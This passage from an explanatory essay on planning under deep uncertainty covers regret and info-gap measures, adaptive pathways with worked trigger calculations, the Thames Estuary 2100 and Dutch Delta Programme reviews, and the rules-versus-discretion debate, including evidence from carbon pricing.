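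Another weakness of regret is that it compares a strategy only with the alternatives that someone thought to include. A strategy can therefore have no regret in a future where every strategy considered ends in disaster. In Safety Valve's worst future, even the best policy considered made the world worse off, so it would be sensible to look for other policies.

Choosing a strategy by its largest regret can also mislead. In another sample, of 5,000 futures, No Increase had the smallest maximum regret of the five strategies compared, so Savage's rule would have selected it. Yet it had higher regret than taking no action in many more futures. The earlier search had also found a regret of 13 points for the same strategy, so its measured worst case depended on which futures the researchers examined.

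### The dispute over info-gap theory

Researchers have proposed many other measures of robustness, and these can conflict. The title of a 2018 paper by McPhail and colleagues, discussed in *Review 3-2022* (2022), asks why they "give different results". The sharpest dispute is over info-gap decision theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim set out in a 2001 book for cases of severe uncertainty.

An info-gap analysis starts with a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result. It then asks how wrong the estimate could be, in any direction, before a decision might fall short. If u is the unknown quantity, ũ the estimate and r the minimum result, the robustness of a decision q is

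the largest α for which R(q, u) ≥ r whenever u is within α of ũ

where R(q, u) is the result. The decision with the largest α is the most robust.

Suppose a farmer expects 40 centimetres of rain a year but thinks anything from 0 to 100 is possible. One crop gives an acceptable harvest with 25 to 55 centimetres, and another with 30 to 100. The first can tolerate an error of 15 centimetres in either direction, but the second can tolerate only 10, because it fails below 30 centimetres. Info-gap therefore ranks the first crop higher, even though that crop succeeds over 30 centimetres of the possible range and the second over 70.

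Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, argues that info-gap is unsuitable for the severe uncertainty it is meant to handle, because it examines only the neighbourhood of an estimate that, under such uncertainty, may be far from the truth. He also shows that its measure is a simple case of Abraham Wald's maximin rule from around 1940, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), he says that the 1972 proposal by Rosenhead and colleagues searches for the widest range of satisfactory outcomes, while info-gap does not.

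In a book chapter whose abstract Sniedovich (2022) quotes, supporters of info-gap emphasise that a planner who demands a better result has to accept a smaller margin for error. A planner who demands exactly what the best estimate predicts has no margin at all. This is useful to know, and it remains true even if info-gap is only a special case of Wald's rule.

Sniedovich's point about the estimate is harder to answer. If the farmer has good records and a stable climate, rainfall will probably be close to 40 centimetres, and following info-gap is sensible. If the estimate is little better than a guess, a large margin around it means little. But counting the whole range also involves a judgement, because it gives 95 centimetres of rain the same weight as 45. The farmer has to decide, independently of either method, whether to trust the estimate or the range.

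### Keeping watch on a plan's assumptions

Planners can use some of these ideas without a computer or a score. In the 1990s James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning, which the US Army has used. According to Lempert and colleagues, planners using this method start from an existing plan, look for weaknesses in it, and add three kinds of protection. Shaping actions are meant to influence which future comes about, and hedging actions limit the damage if a bad one does. Signposts are things planners monitor to tell when they should change course.

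Boston's reliance on shore defences assumes, among other things, that the sea will not rise too fast for them and that the city could still build a barrier later. Planners could use the quantities they would track under Hanson's approach, such as the rate of sea-level rise, as signposts. The city could hedge by keeping the land needed for a barrier free of new buildings. It could help shape the outcome by settling in advance who would pay for the barrier, since a long dispute would add to the lead time.

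The weakness of this approach is that people can watch only the assumptions they have noticed. In the century study, the computer search showed that No Increase depended on pollution control in the South staying affordable, and Safety Valve was designed in response. A simulation can therefore help planners choose which assumptions to watch. They still have to decide what reading on each signpost should trigger a change. Dutch planners do this in advance with what they call adaptive pathways.

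## Decision points set in advance: flood defence in London and the Netherlands

The Dutch government wanted its plans to depend less on any one set of climate scenarios. When scientists published new national scenarios in 2006, officials had to change regulations and update every strategic plan based on the old ones. Researchers responded by starting with a measure, such as a sea wall, instead of a scenario, and asking how much the climate could change before the measure stopped working. A wall that can cope with 60 cm of sea-level rise can do so whether the rise takes 40 years or 150. Planners then need scenarios only to estimate when the sea will have risen 60 cm, so a new scenario may change only the dates in a plan.

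In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot and colleagues (2013) combined this idea with earlier work on signposts and hedging to create a complete planning method. They used it to draw up a plan for managing water in the Rhine delta.

### From a goal to a map of routes

Planners who use the method first define success in measurable terms. In a practice case about an invented Dutch river, the Waas, low water has stopped boats for an average of 29 days a year. The planners aim to cut this to below 2% of the year, or about seven days. They also list what they do not know, such as how much less rain will fall in summer.

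Planners then look for the tipping point of the present arrangements, the conditions in which they would no longer meet the goal. They do the same for each measure that might come next, and drop any that would hardly help.

Planners next join the measures into sequences, or pathways, in which a new measure takes over before the last one fails. The result often looks like a metro map, with a line for each measure and stations where planners can change from one to another. Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016), in *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, give a simplified map with four measures. Present policy fails after four years. Measures A and D would each then work for a century in every climate scenario. Measure B would last only about five more years, after which planners would have to switch to one of the others. Measure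 C would last the century unless the climate changed a great deal, in which case they would have to switch to A or D, or add B to it. If A and D are expensive, planners can use B for those five years while they learn whether C is likely to be enough. Whether B is worth its cost depends largely on how much of the spending on it is wasted when planners switch.

Planners use the map to decide what to do now, including which measures to take first and how to keep later ones possible, such as by leaving land undeveloped. They also choose signposts to monitor and set a trigger for each, the value at which they begin a prepared change to the plan. A good signpost gives few false alarms and enough warning for the next measure to be working before the current one fails.

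Kwakkel and colleagues applied both this method and robust decision making to the Waas and found that they complement each other. Robust decision making uses computer searches to find when a plan would fail, but it offers little guidance on where to put the triggers.

### Working back from the point of failure

Suppose a city's sea wall fails at 60 cm of sea-level rise. The sea has already risen 20 cm, and a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. The city has to start while there is still room for the rise that will happen during those 30 years:

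trigger = failure level − (rate of rise × lead time)

| Rate of rise | Wall fails in | Work must start when the rise reaches | Time left before starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm a year | 80 years | 45 cm | 50 years |
| 10 mm a year | 40 years | 30 cm | 10 years |

Doubling the rate halves the time until the wall fails, but the time left before work must start falls by four fifths. At about 13 mm a year, the city would have to start almost immediately. The city has to monitor the rate of rise as well as the level, because the rate determines where the trigger should be set.

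The rate may also change after work begins. If the city starts at 45 cm and the sea then speeds up to 10 mm a year, the old wall will fail in 15 years, halfway through the work on its replacement. Starting at 30 cm is safer, but if the sea keeps rising at 5 mm a year, the new wall will be ready 30 years before anyone needs it. At a discount rate of 3%, paying 30 years early makes the wall 2.4 times as expensive in present terms, though a city with a lot to lose could still be better off building too early than too late.

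The city can also shorten the lead time by doing the preparatory work now. Design, permits and buying land take perhaps ten of the 30 years and cost little compared with construction. Once they are done, the city will need 20 years' warning instead of 30.

### London's plan for the Thames

London has worked this way since 2012, when the Environment Agency and its partners published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the plan was the first British strategy to recommend measures against tidal flooding for a range of possible climates. The defences protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion. They consist of 330 km of walls, embankments, gates and smaller barriers, and the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, in use since 1982.

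The barrier is limited by how often it can close as well as by its height. The agency closes the gates when it forecasts a tide that could come over the walls upstream, so it will have to close them more often as the sea rises. Each closure interrupts shipping and leaves less time for maintenance, so the agency wants to keep the average at or below 50 a year. Raising the upstream walls would let it leave the gates open for more tides. The tipping point for those walls comes when closures average 50 a year, which could happen well before the sea is too high for the barrier itself.

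The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, how the barriers operate, people and property, erosion, habitat, the social and commercial value of the riverside, and attitudes to flood risk. Its *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that staff review the indicators every five years and update the whole plan every ten. The reasoning behind the review-interval formula supports long gaps like these if a full update is expensive and the plan's errors grow slowly.

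The first full update came out in April 2023:

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide on the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |

The agency had already expected the upstream change in its 2021 review, two years earlier. In that review, it adopted the highest sea-level scenario in the latest national projections, a rise of 1.15 metres at Southend between 1990 and 2100. It also found that ordinary spring tides were starting from a higher level than the 2012 plan had assumed. Both meant that the barrier would sooner reach 50 closures a year.

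Downstream, the agency lowered its estimate of the present height of a severe storm tide. That change alone could have justified a later deadline, but the agency kept 2040. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream work from 5 years to between 10 and 15, so planning would have to start by 2030 at the latest, even without counting construction time.

The decision about the barrier moved for a different reason. The date by which London needs the barrier's successor did not change, but the Environment Agency wanted enough time for planning and approval before construction, so it in effect raised the lead time from 20 years to 30. If the new figure is right and London had kept to the old schedule, the successor would have opened around 2080, ten years late. River gauges could not have revealed this error. Officials found it by checking their assumptions about how long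 the work takes, so those assumptions should be among the signposts too.

The update also kept every option for the barrier open. In 2012 the two best options appeared to be upgrading the present barrier at Woolwich and building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer together, so the agency also kept a new barrier at Gravesend Reach and a scheme to store floodwater under consideration. It will reassess them all by 2030. If London had committed to one of the first two in 2012, it would have chosen it for an advantage that had largely disappeared by 2023.

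The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the Thames Estuary 2100 plan from 2023 to 2100 at about £16.2 billion, roughly 50% more than in 2012. The agency attributes the increase to inflation, defences that are deteriorating faster than expected, and a better understanding of the present system. It does not say how much each contributed, so the increase after inflation could be much smaller than 50%. Government grants will not cover the cost, so the agency has to find contributions from businesses, landowners and others who benefit.

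### The Dutch programme and its two reassessments

The Netherlands has run a national Delta Programme since 2010. It covers flooding, fresh water and the design of towns and countryside for a changing climate. Its 2015 edition set out five "delta decisions" and a separate decision on the sand that protects the coast. A delta commissioner reports to the government every year, and every six years the programme reassesses the decisions and the regional strategies built on them.

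Between reassessments, a Signal Group watches for developments that could affect the plan. According to the Delta Programme, the group includes members from the national weather institute, the statistics office, a university and several research bodies. The group warned that sea-level rise might be accelerating, and in 2019 the infrastructure minister started a long-term research programme on the subject. This was a sensible response to an uncertain warning, because research costs far less than building and helps officials decide whether to build.

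The first reassessment changed relatively little. Deltaprogramma (2020) presented the results in the edition for 2021, whose title translates roughly as "working steadily on course". That edition included proposals to update the flood-safety and sand decisions. The Rotterdam region also adopted a renewed strategy for 2020 to 2026 (Deltaprogramma Rijnmond-Drechtsteden, 2020).

The second reassessment was far more critical. On 7 September 2026, after a summer of severe drought, the delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, gave the results to the infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans. Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026) reports the conclusion that continuing on the present course "is not an option", because the climate is changing faster than planners had foreseen. *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*,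 from the regional water board HHNK, explains that the reassessment separated choices that would last from those that officials should improve, adjust or prepare to replace.

The announcement and the outline of the edition for 2027, by Deltaprogramma (2026), show what happened to each of the original decisions:

| Original decision | After the 2026 reassessment |
|---|---|
| Flood safety | Keep the goal of basic protection for everyone behind the dikes by 2050; continue strengthening dikes; reserve land along all large waters for later work |
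| Sand | Continue adding sand to the coast; keep enough available for the future |
| Fresh water | Keep the goal of resilience to shortages by 2050; set targets for how much water will be available; publish expected shortages |
| IJsselmeer, the largest freshwater lake | Change the lake's level in steps so that it can supply more water |
| Rhine–Meuse delta | Start preparing to replace the Maeslant barrier; work towards a decision on the river mouth |
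| Spatial adaptation | Build adaptation into planning policy; set specific goals and monitor progress |

The reassessment therefore confirmed the sand decision and the main goals for 2050, and called for more work to reach them. The bigger changes concern the IJsselmeer, the river mouth and the use of land. Verdaas also advises accepting that some areas will become salty and that farmers there will have to work differently. This goes further than anything in London's update, where the agency moved deadlines but did not change how high it intends to raise its walls.

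Like the Thames Barrier, the Maeslant barrier, a pair of movable gates near Rotterdam, has to close more often as the sea rises. The Deltaprogramma explains that the Netherlands could let the water rise higher before closing it, but would then have to strengthen the dikes behind it, keep land free for that work, and build higher on land outside the dikes. Officials had expected to replace the barrier because of its age more than the rising sea, probably between 2070 and 2100. The country may still need to decide decades earlier, because the river mouth is also a shipping route, and closing it off would affect the future of Rotterdam's port.

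DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026), citing the broadcaster NOS, reports that the country spends about 1% of GDP, or just over €11 billion a year, on flood defence, fresh water and climate-proofing, and needs to spend at least 2%. New pumps at IJmuiden to push river water out to sea would alone cost around €2 billion. The pumping station there protects some 4 million people.

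A reassessment does not guarantee funding. On 16 October, less than six weeks after receiving the advice, the Dutch government sent parliament a letter about its infrastructure funds. *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Kostić over de prioritering* (Karremans, 2026) answers a member of parliament's questions about the letter. By the member's account, the government would withdraw the money for a programme on the country's large waters from 2033, and move €567 million to repairing concrete infrastructure. Karremans replied that maintenance had needed considerably more money for years. The cut shows that new water projects have to compete hard with repairs to existing infrastructure, but not that the government rejected the advice on floods, because the programme is mainly about nature and water quality.

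### Has revision saved money?

In both countries, reviews led planners to correct mistakes in their original plans. Without the reviews, London would have raised its upstream walls 15 years later than planners now think safe and left too little time to replace its barrier. The Dutch would have kept managing the IJsselmeer for a supply of river water that is shrinking in dry periods.

It is harder to say how much of this they owe to setting the reviews in advance. Sensible officials with a fixed plan would probably also have noticed faster sea-level rise and asked to change the plan. But the 2012 schedule gave officials no reason to look at the barrier decision for decades. A mistaken lead time causes no visible trouble until it is too late to correct, so a scheduled review is a good way to find it.

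No evidence yet shows that revisable plans cost less in total, and London's plan cannot be compared with a fixed plan carried out in the same city on the same river. The 50% increase in the Thames estimate is not evidence against revision either, because a fixed plan would also have faced inflation and deteriorating walls. Most of the possible saving depends on choosing the right replacement for the Thames Barrier, which the agency does not have to do until 2040. Any calculation of the saving would also have to subtract the cost of the staff who monitor and update the plan.

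Nearly all the important changes have been towards earlier or larger works. If the original planners had been equally likely to err in either direction, some deadlines would probably have been postponed. London has completed only one full update and the Netherlands two reassessments, so this could be chance. The original plans may also have been too optimistic, or planners may accept bad news more readily than good. The downstream Thames deadline suggests the latter, because the agency had one reason to postpone it and did not. This caution is reasonable when a flood would cost far more than building a wall early, but it removes some of the savings that revision might have brought.

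### Signals that arrive late

Critics of adaptive plans point out that a signal may become clear only after the time to act has passed. Closures of the Thames Barrier, for example, matter directly to the people who run it, but their number varies greatly with the weather and with long tidal cycles. The agency closed the barrier 50 times in the year to mid-2014, yet only eight of the years from 1982 to 2020 had more than five closures. By 2021 the agency had found no statistically significant increase in closures. If its trigger had been a single year with 50 closures, it would have started raising walls in 2014 because of one unusual year. River flows are just as difficult to interpret. Of those the agency analysed, 93% had increased over 30 years, but it could not tell whether this was due to chance.

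Sea level is a steadier signpost. At Southend it rose by about 1.4 mm a year on average between 1911 and 2018, and by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. Even so, measuring a change in the rate takes a long time. Suppose each yearly reading differs from the trend by a random amount with a standard deviation of 25 mm. The standard error of a rate estimated from n yearly readings is then

25 × √(12/(n³ − n)) mm a year

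With ten readings, the 95% margin is about 5.4 mm a year either way, so a measured rate of 7.5 mm would be consistent with a true rate of 5 or 10. With 20 readings, the margin falls to 1.9 mm. But if the sea was rising at 10 mm a year, the city in the earlier example had to start work within ten years, before new readings alone could show whether the true rate was 5 or 10 mm.

One reply is that planners can also use projections from climate models, so they need not wait for a trend to show up in the gauges. London did this when it adopted the highest scenario, a rise of 1.15 metres over 110 years. That averages more than 10 mm a year, almost three times the rate measured since 1990. The agency notes that the measured rise is so far comparable to this scenario, which projects most of the rise for later decades. If the rise does not speed up as much as projected, London will have raised some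 walls too early.

Planners can also match the size of the step to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence may justify research or a new design, but a contract for a barrier should require much stronger evidence. Designers of pathways therefore look for signposts that change steadily, even if these are less closely tied to the policy's goal than floods or barrier closures.

These replies answer much of the criticism for measures that take a few years, but less of it for a barrier with a 30-year lead time. Someone will still have to use a long-range projection to decide on such a barrier. A trigger can at most ensure that they decide in time and use the latest projection.

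### The price of reserved land

Keeping an option open often means keeping land empty, and both London and the Netherlands have little to spare. The £16.2 billion for the Thames includes money to secure land for future defences. The Dutch reassessment calls for reserving areas along the rivers soon, but the country also needs space for housing, farming and energy.

Suppose a city could earn £4 million a year by letting developers build on a riverside site. If it keeps the site empty for 30 years, it gives up income worth £69 million today at a discount rate of 4%. If it allows the buildings and then needs the site for a flood barrier, it will have to spend an extra £400 million in 30 years to buy and clear them, which is worth £123 million today. Reserving the land makes sense only if the chance of needing it is above 56%.

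Defenders of reserving land reply that it can still be used. If sports fields, grazing or temporary buildings brought in half the lost income, the city should reserve the site whenever the chance of needing it was above 28%. London's planners also hope to set some defences back from the river and open the space in between for recreation at low tide. Planners still have to specify which sites they need, for what, and until when. Otherwise, a policy to "keep space free" could stop building along a whole river for the sake of a few sites. Once London chose an option, it could release the sites held for the others, so deciding on the barrier in 2040 instead of 2050 could also free land ten years sooner.

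### When a review takes the place of a decision

The more common worry is that officials will go on reviewing because deciding is unpleasant. In 2024 the delta commissioner wrote that the reassessment would prepare far-reaching choices about the Maeslant barrier and the river mouth (Deltaprogramma, 2024). When the results arrived two years later, the advice was to start preparing to replace the barrier and to work towards a decision on the river mouth. Deltaprogramma (2026) describes new research and development agendas to prepare for choices that the country cannot or need not make yet. About ten years earlier, the Dutch cabinet had agreed with an evaluation committee that the programme must not get stuck in making and adjusting plans.

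Some of these choices can wait. The Maeslant barrier should last into the second half of the century, and a decision now would rest on poorer information about sea-level rise than a later one. Waiting is reasonable as long as officials use the time to prepare. But ENW, the Dutch network of flood-safety experts, found that a report on when sea-level rise would cause problems, and which measures could follow, could be a stronger basis for adaptive decisions. The programme's long-term triggers may therefore still need work.

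The record on smaller measures is worse, and the need to learn more cannot explain it. The Algemene Rekenkamer, the national audit office, examined freshwater measures from the programme's first phase (2015 to 2021) in *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026). Nearly three quarters were late. Measures in the main water system were late by three years on average, and total spending reached €513 million, 40% above budget. The minister had regarded these measures as easy to carry out, and many were already planned before the programme adopted them. A new rule for managing the level of the IJsselmeer took effect five years late. Monitoring equipment to measure the flow of one branch of the Rhine continuously was four years late.

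The auditors found that measures often ran on time when the minister shared the cost and brought in local authorities early enough. They did not blame the six-yearly reassessments for delays, and a fixed plan with the same budget and officials might well have been just as late. The Delta Programme as a whole also has a funding gap too large for more frequent reviews to close. Its report *Choosing, sharing and adapting* estimates that the programme's measures will cost about €38 billion between 2015 and 2050, against a budget of €29 billion.

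Delay is still harder to recognise in a revisable plan, because a late decision can look like patience. Dates help, and the Environment Agency has set them for the Thames Barrier, so outsiders will be able to tell if it is late. It will be much harder to tell if the Dutch are late, because the advice there is to prepare "in time" for the end of the storm barriers' lives. The agency published its 2023 update a few months later than planned, which probably did little harm. But if the 2040 decision slips, the new barrier will probably be late too, because the schedule already uses the full 30 years.

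## When binding commitment does better

The freedom to change a plan can do harm before anyone uses it if other people expect a change. Home buyers, investors and rival companies often act now on what they expect someone else to do years later, whereas the sea will rise at the same rate whatever London and the Netherlands plan.

According to Fischer (1988), in *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, the case for binding a central bank by rules seemed weak until 1977, because a bank that was free to choose could always adopt whatever policy a good rule would have required. The case for revisable plans relies on the same reasoning. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this reasoning can fail even when the people in charge are well informed and want the best for everyone.

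### Houses on a flood plain

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. The numbers here are only an illustration. Ten households would each gain 5 by building there but lose 10 to floods. A dam to protect them would cost 80.

If all ten build, a government free to choose will spend 80 on the dam to save 100. The households can predict this, so they move in. They gain 50 between them, the dam costs 80, and society ends up 30 worse off. If the government could credibly refuse to build the dam, each household would expect to lose 5 by moving in, so all of them would stay away and society would lose nothing.

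This is time inconsistency, where the best policy to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. By the time the government decides about the dam, the houses are there, and it can no longer influence whether people build them. The problem arises even though the government isn't short-sighted, and Kydland and Prescott stress that it need not be "stupid or evil" either.

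The problem arises even in a society of identical households, as Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, so it doesn't depend on a conflict between home buyers and taxpayers. Suppose the ten households are the whole country and share the cost of the dam equally. If nine have built, the government will build the dam and tax everyone 8. The tenth household pays the tax either way, so it gains 5 by building too. Each household ends up 3 worse off than if none had built.

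Kydland and Prescott's general version has two periods. People do x₁ in the first and x₂ in the second, the government's policy in the second is π₂, and S is society's welfare. A government that chooses π₂ when the time comes treats x₁ as settled. One that could bind itself beforehand would also take account of

∂x₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The first factor is how much people's early behaviour depends on the policy they expect. The second is how much that behaviour matters to society, directly and through what people do later. If either is zero, choosing afresh loses nothing. Neither is likely to be zero for a harbour barrier. If developers expect Boston to build one, they may put up more buildings on low ground, which would strengthen the case for the barrier.

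Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that keeps updating its policy, much as a receding-horizon planner would. The government varied an investment tax credit to steady an industry, repeatedly estimating how firms had responded and choosing a new policy. In one case, the first two rounds helped, but results worsened after the third, and the government ended up doing decidedly worse than if it had left the credit alone. In another, the industry's swings grew with every round. Most cases settled down, but the researchers always found a simple rule that would have worked better, usually by a wide margin.

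These simulations assume that firms forecast policy correctly on average, which is optimistic. They also assume that the government never realises its own revisions are changing how firms behave, though a real government might. Even so, the results undermine the earlier ranking of planning methods, in which replanning did at least as well as a fixed sequence, because that ranking assumed that nobody reacted to the planner.

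Refusing to build the dam is also risky, because the households may disbelieve the refusal and move in anyway. A government that keeps its word then has to leave them unprotected from floods, and society loses 50 instead of 30. With these numbers, binding the government is better on average only if the chance that the households move in anyway is below 60%.

### Giving up options to influence an opponent

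Commitment can also strengthen a bargainer, because giving up an option can change what the opponent does. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Just telling the seller that $16,000 is his limit won't convince her. But suppose he makes a binding bet with a third person and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in all, so the seller can believe that he will walk away.

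Governments do something similar when they negotiate under a law they can't change in time. Their negotiators can refuse a concession more convincingly than if they were free to make it.

The tactic is risky. If the seller has made a binding promise of their own not to accept less than $19,000, there is no sale. When the tactic works in a case like this, the buyer's gain is the seller's loss, so its success doesn't show that commitment benefits society.

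Deterrence is a better example, because both sides gain if nobody attacks. A country may threaten a war it would not want to fight after an attack. If it can reconsider at that point, the attacker may expect it to back down. Schelling suggests that the country could station a small force that could not escape, which makes full resistance more likely and the threat more believable. If the threat works, the country never has to carry it out.

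*Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling's approach misrepresents what happened in two of his own cases, Cuba and Vietnam, and attributes this to the language of microeconomics and a narrow American view of the Cold War. This criticism doesn't refute the logic of the house sale, but it makes that logic a poor guide to how governments will read each other's threats. A country that bound itself for decades would also have to stand by its threat in circumstances nobody had foreseen.

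### Investors who have to rely on a policy

Pindyck's factory owner waits because the price might fall after the money is spent. A firm considering a low-carbon furnace has the same reason to wait if the government keeps its options open and might later weaken its climate policy. Pindyck suggests that stable, credible policy may do much more for investment than tax incentives or interest rates.

Kydland and Prescott make a similar point about oil. Supporters of a tax on the oil companies' "excessive" profits in the 1970s argued, correctly, that it would not affect past investments. But companies that expected more such taxes would invest less in new supplies. For the same reason, workers who controlled a government might choose a constitution that stopped them from seizing capitalists' wealth. People would then save more, and wages would rise.

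Carbon pricing provides some evidence. Under the EU's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, power stations and large factories need an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The cap on total allowances falls over time. A clean furnace usually pays off only if allowances stay expensive for years.

For *When Do Firms Invest Green?* (2026), Dolls, Link and colleagues asked 830 German manufacturers to consider five hypothetical green projects each and rate their willingness to invest from −5 to +5. The researchers randomly varied the expected carbon price and how far the actual price might deviate from it. Average willingness was −0.44 at an expected price of €50 a tonne and 0.92 at €175. It was 1.00 when the price was certain, but −0.32 when the price could be anything from zero to twice the expected figure. Each percentage point of uncertainty reduced willingness as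 much as a drop of about €1.40 in the expected price.

Beliefs about the government seemed to matter just as much. Firms that considered climate policy credible averaged 1.44, compared with 0.09 for those that did not. Firms that saw a high risk of a policy reversal responded only about half as strongly to higher prices as other firms. But Dolls and colleagues could not assign these beliefs at random, so greener firms may simply have more faith in climate policy. Firms also risked no money by saying they would pursue an imaginary project.

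Investors with real money at stake also responded to uncertainty about the carbon price. In *Carbon VIX*, Fuchs, Stroebel and Terstegge (2026) used the prices of options on allowances to measure expected swings in the carbon price, and studied the shares of 201 European companies that help others cut emissions. Between 2018 and 2022, a rise of one percentage point in this uncertainty hurt the shares about as much as a €0.98 fall in the carbon price. It had no such effect from 2013 to 2017, when allowances cost only about €6 and firms had little reason to care. The €0.98 figure is close to the €1.40 from the survey, but the two studies define uncertainty differently, so the similarity may be partly luck.

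Most other studies have similar findings. In the model in *Random carbon tax policy and investment into emission abatement technologies* (2024), emissions were lower under a predictable tax than they were on average under a tax that changed at random. Basaglia, Berestycki and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Policy Uncertainty and Firms' and Investors' Behavior*, found that uncertainty about climate policy reduced investment, research and clean patents among exposed firms. But *Carbon Price Volatility, Carbon Emissions and Investments*, a study of New Zealand's carbon market, found that irreversible investment rose with volatility. Stricter policy might raise both volatility and investment, but the result is still a reason not to treat the question as settled.

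Uncertain prices are also different from revisable policies. After the 2008 financial crisis, industry produced less and needed fewer allowances, and the carbon price fell from €20–30 to below €5. It stayed low until reforms that took effect in 2018 began to remove the surplus allowances. According to Dolls and colleagues, these reforms and stricter climate targets helped push the price towards €100. The original cap therefore gave investors a very unreliable price, and revising the system made it much more useful to them. Investors need whatever determines their return to be stable, and keeping it stable may require the government to adjust something else.

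### Rivals who won't wait

As with Pindyck's factory, waiting gains a firm nothing if a rival takes the market first. An irreversible investment may even keep the rival out. Suppose a plant costs 60 and earns 100 if it is the only one in the market, but 40 if there are two. If one firm has built a plant that it can't resell, a rival would lose 20 by entering, so it stays away. But if the first firm has the flexibility to return its plant for a full refund, the rival can expect to drive it out, because the first firm would rather take back 60 than stay and earn 40.

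The business scholar Pankaj Ghemawat treats this idea as central to strategy in *Commitment* (1991). He defines commitment as the tendency of a strategy to persist, which can come from large investments, permanently lost opportunities, delays before a strategy takes effect, or inertia. In a review of the book, F. M. Scherer explains that such persistence can produce lasting differences between companies and makes a successful strategy harder to imitate.

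Nokia lost by waiting. IESE Insight's *Sunk costs and competitive advantage in the era of digital business* says that by the time Nokia clearly needed to change, it had in effect locked itself out of smartphones by not investing early enough. But Ghemawat also counts inertia as a source of commitment, and a company can be as firmly committed to a failing product as to a good one. His theory is better at explaining why early choices last than at helping managers decide which ones to make.

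### People who reopen a decision to escape it

Kydland and Prescott assume a government that wants what is best for society. In practice, many people who ask for a review want to escape the burdens of the original decision. This is a separate problem, because a revision made for that reason can do harm even if nobody anticipated it.

In early 2026, several European leaders called for changes to the carbon market. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said on 11 February that the EU should revise or postpone the system if it did not help companies become carbon-free. The Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, wanted to cap the price at €30, according to S&P Global's *European carbon prices slide* (2026). SteelOrbis' *EU carbon prices fall as leaders call for ETS revision* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the price fell about 7% to €73 on 12 February. Merz revised his position that evening,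 but S&P Global's *EU carbon prices hit fresh lows as political rift over ETS intensifies* (2026) reports an even lower price the next day.

In July, the European Commission proposed lowering the cap more slowly. The yearly reduction, 4.4% from 2028 to 2030, would drop to 3.7% from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036. Agence Europe calculates that the industrial sites in the system would then be almost completely decarbonised in about 2048 instead of 2039. Many companies would also keep free allowances for longer. By November, a leaked compromise offered industry further concessions, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026).

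Some of this may be a sensible response to new facts. Terra Daily's *Battle heats up over EU carbon market reform* notes that the war in Iran had sent energy prices soaring, and a policy that ignored this could have closed factories that Europe would later want. But there is little evidence that companies were about to leave. Bruegel's *The EU emissions trading system works* (2026) describes a survey of more than 300 manufacturers in the system, in which fewer than 2% planned to relocate abroad over the next five years. The manufacturers' most common complaint was uncertainty about energy prices, carbon prices and regulation. However, only 15% of the companies approached replied, and free allowances may be one reason so few wanted to leave.

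The market's reaction in July was mild. S&P Global reports that the price rose by over 2% after the announcement and then steadied at about €79. Traders had probably expected the changes for months, so the reaction is weak evidence of whether the proposal damaged confidence in the system. Wuppertal Institute's *EU Emissions Trading* describes the worry that even cosmetic reforms could damage confidence, because companies that moved early based their calculations on allowances staying scarce.

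Frequent reviews make this problem worse if pressure comes mainly from one side. If each review has a 20% chance of weakening a policy and nobody restores what it lost, the policy has a 67% chance of being weaker after five reviews. This one-sided pressure is not inevitable, since the Thames and Dutch reviews mostly led to more work. But planners who schedule reviews should ask beforehand who will take part and what they stand to gain.

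### Binding some choices and leaving others open

Defenders of revisable plans can reply that a commitment need not settle everything. Four common compromises help with different problems:

| Problem | Rule with responses stated in advance | Escape clause with a price | Fixed goal, revisable means | Changes in one direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People act on an expected change of policy | Yes | If the price is high enough | Depends on the goal | If it forbids the change they expect |
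| An opponent expects a concession | Yes, if the opponent can see the rule | Up to the price | No | If it forbids the concession |
| Investors fear a reversal | Partly | If they receive the payment | Very little | Yes |
| A rival may enter first | No | Only if leaving is costly enough | No | If the firm can expand but not shrink |
| Interested parties want to escape | Partly | If they have to pay | Partly | If it forbids the change they want |

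The best answer to Kydland and Prescott is a rule that specifies how policy will respond to events. They accept such rules, since a plan in their theory can depend on whatever the government observes. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* similarly distinguishes rules that always require the same action from rules that require different actions in different circumstances.

Suppose the dam will cost either 80 or 20, with equal chances, and everyone will learn which before the households decide. A government free to choose afresh would build it in both cases, so society would lose 30 or gain 30, an average of zero. A government that could never build a dam would also average zero. A rule to build only if the dam costs less than 50, the households' total gain from living there, would avoid the loss and keep the gain, for an average of 15. A plan can therefore meet the argument against choosing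 afresh and still be open to revision, if the triggers for revision are published in advance. A plan that only promises a review leaves people to guess the outcome.

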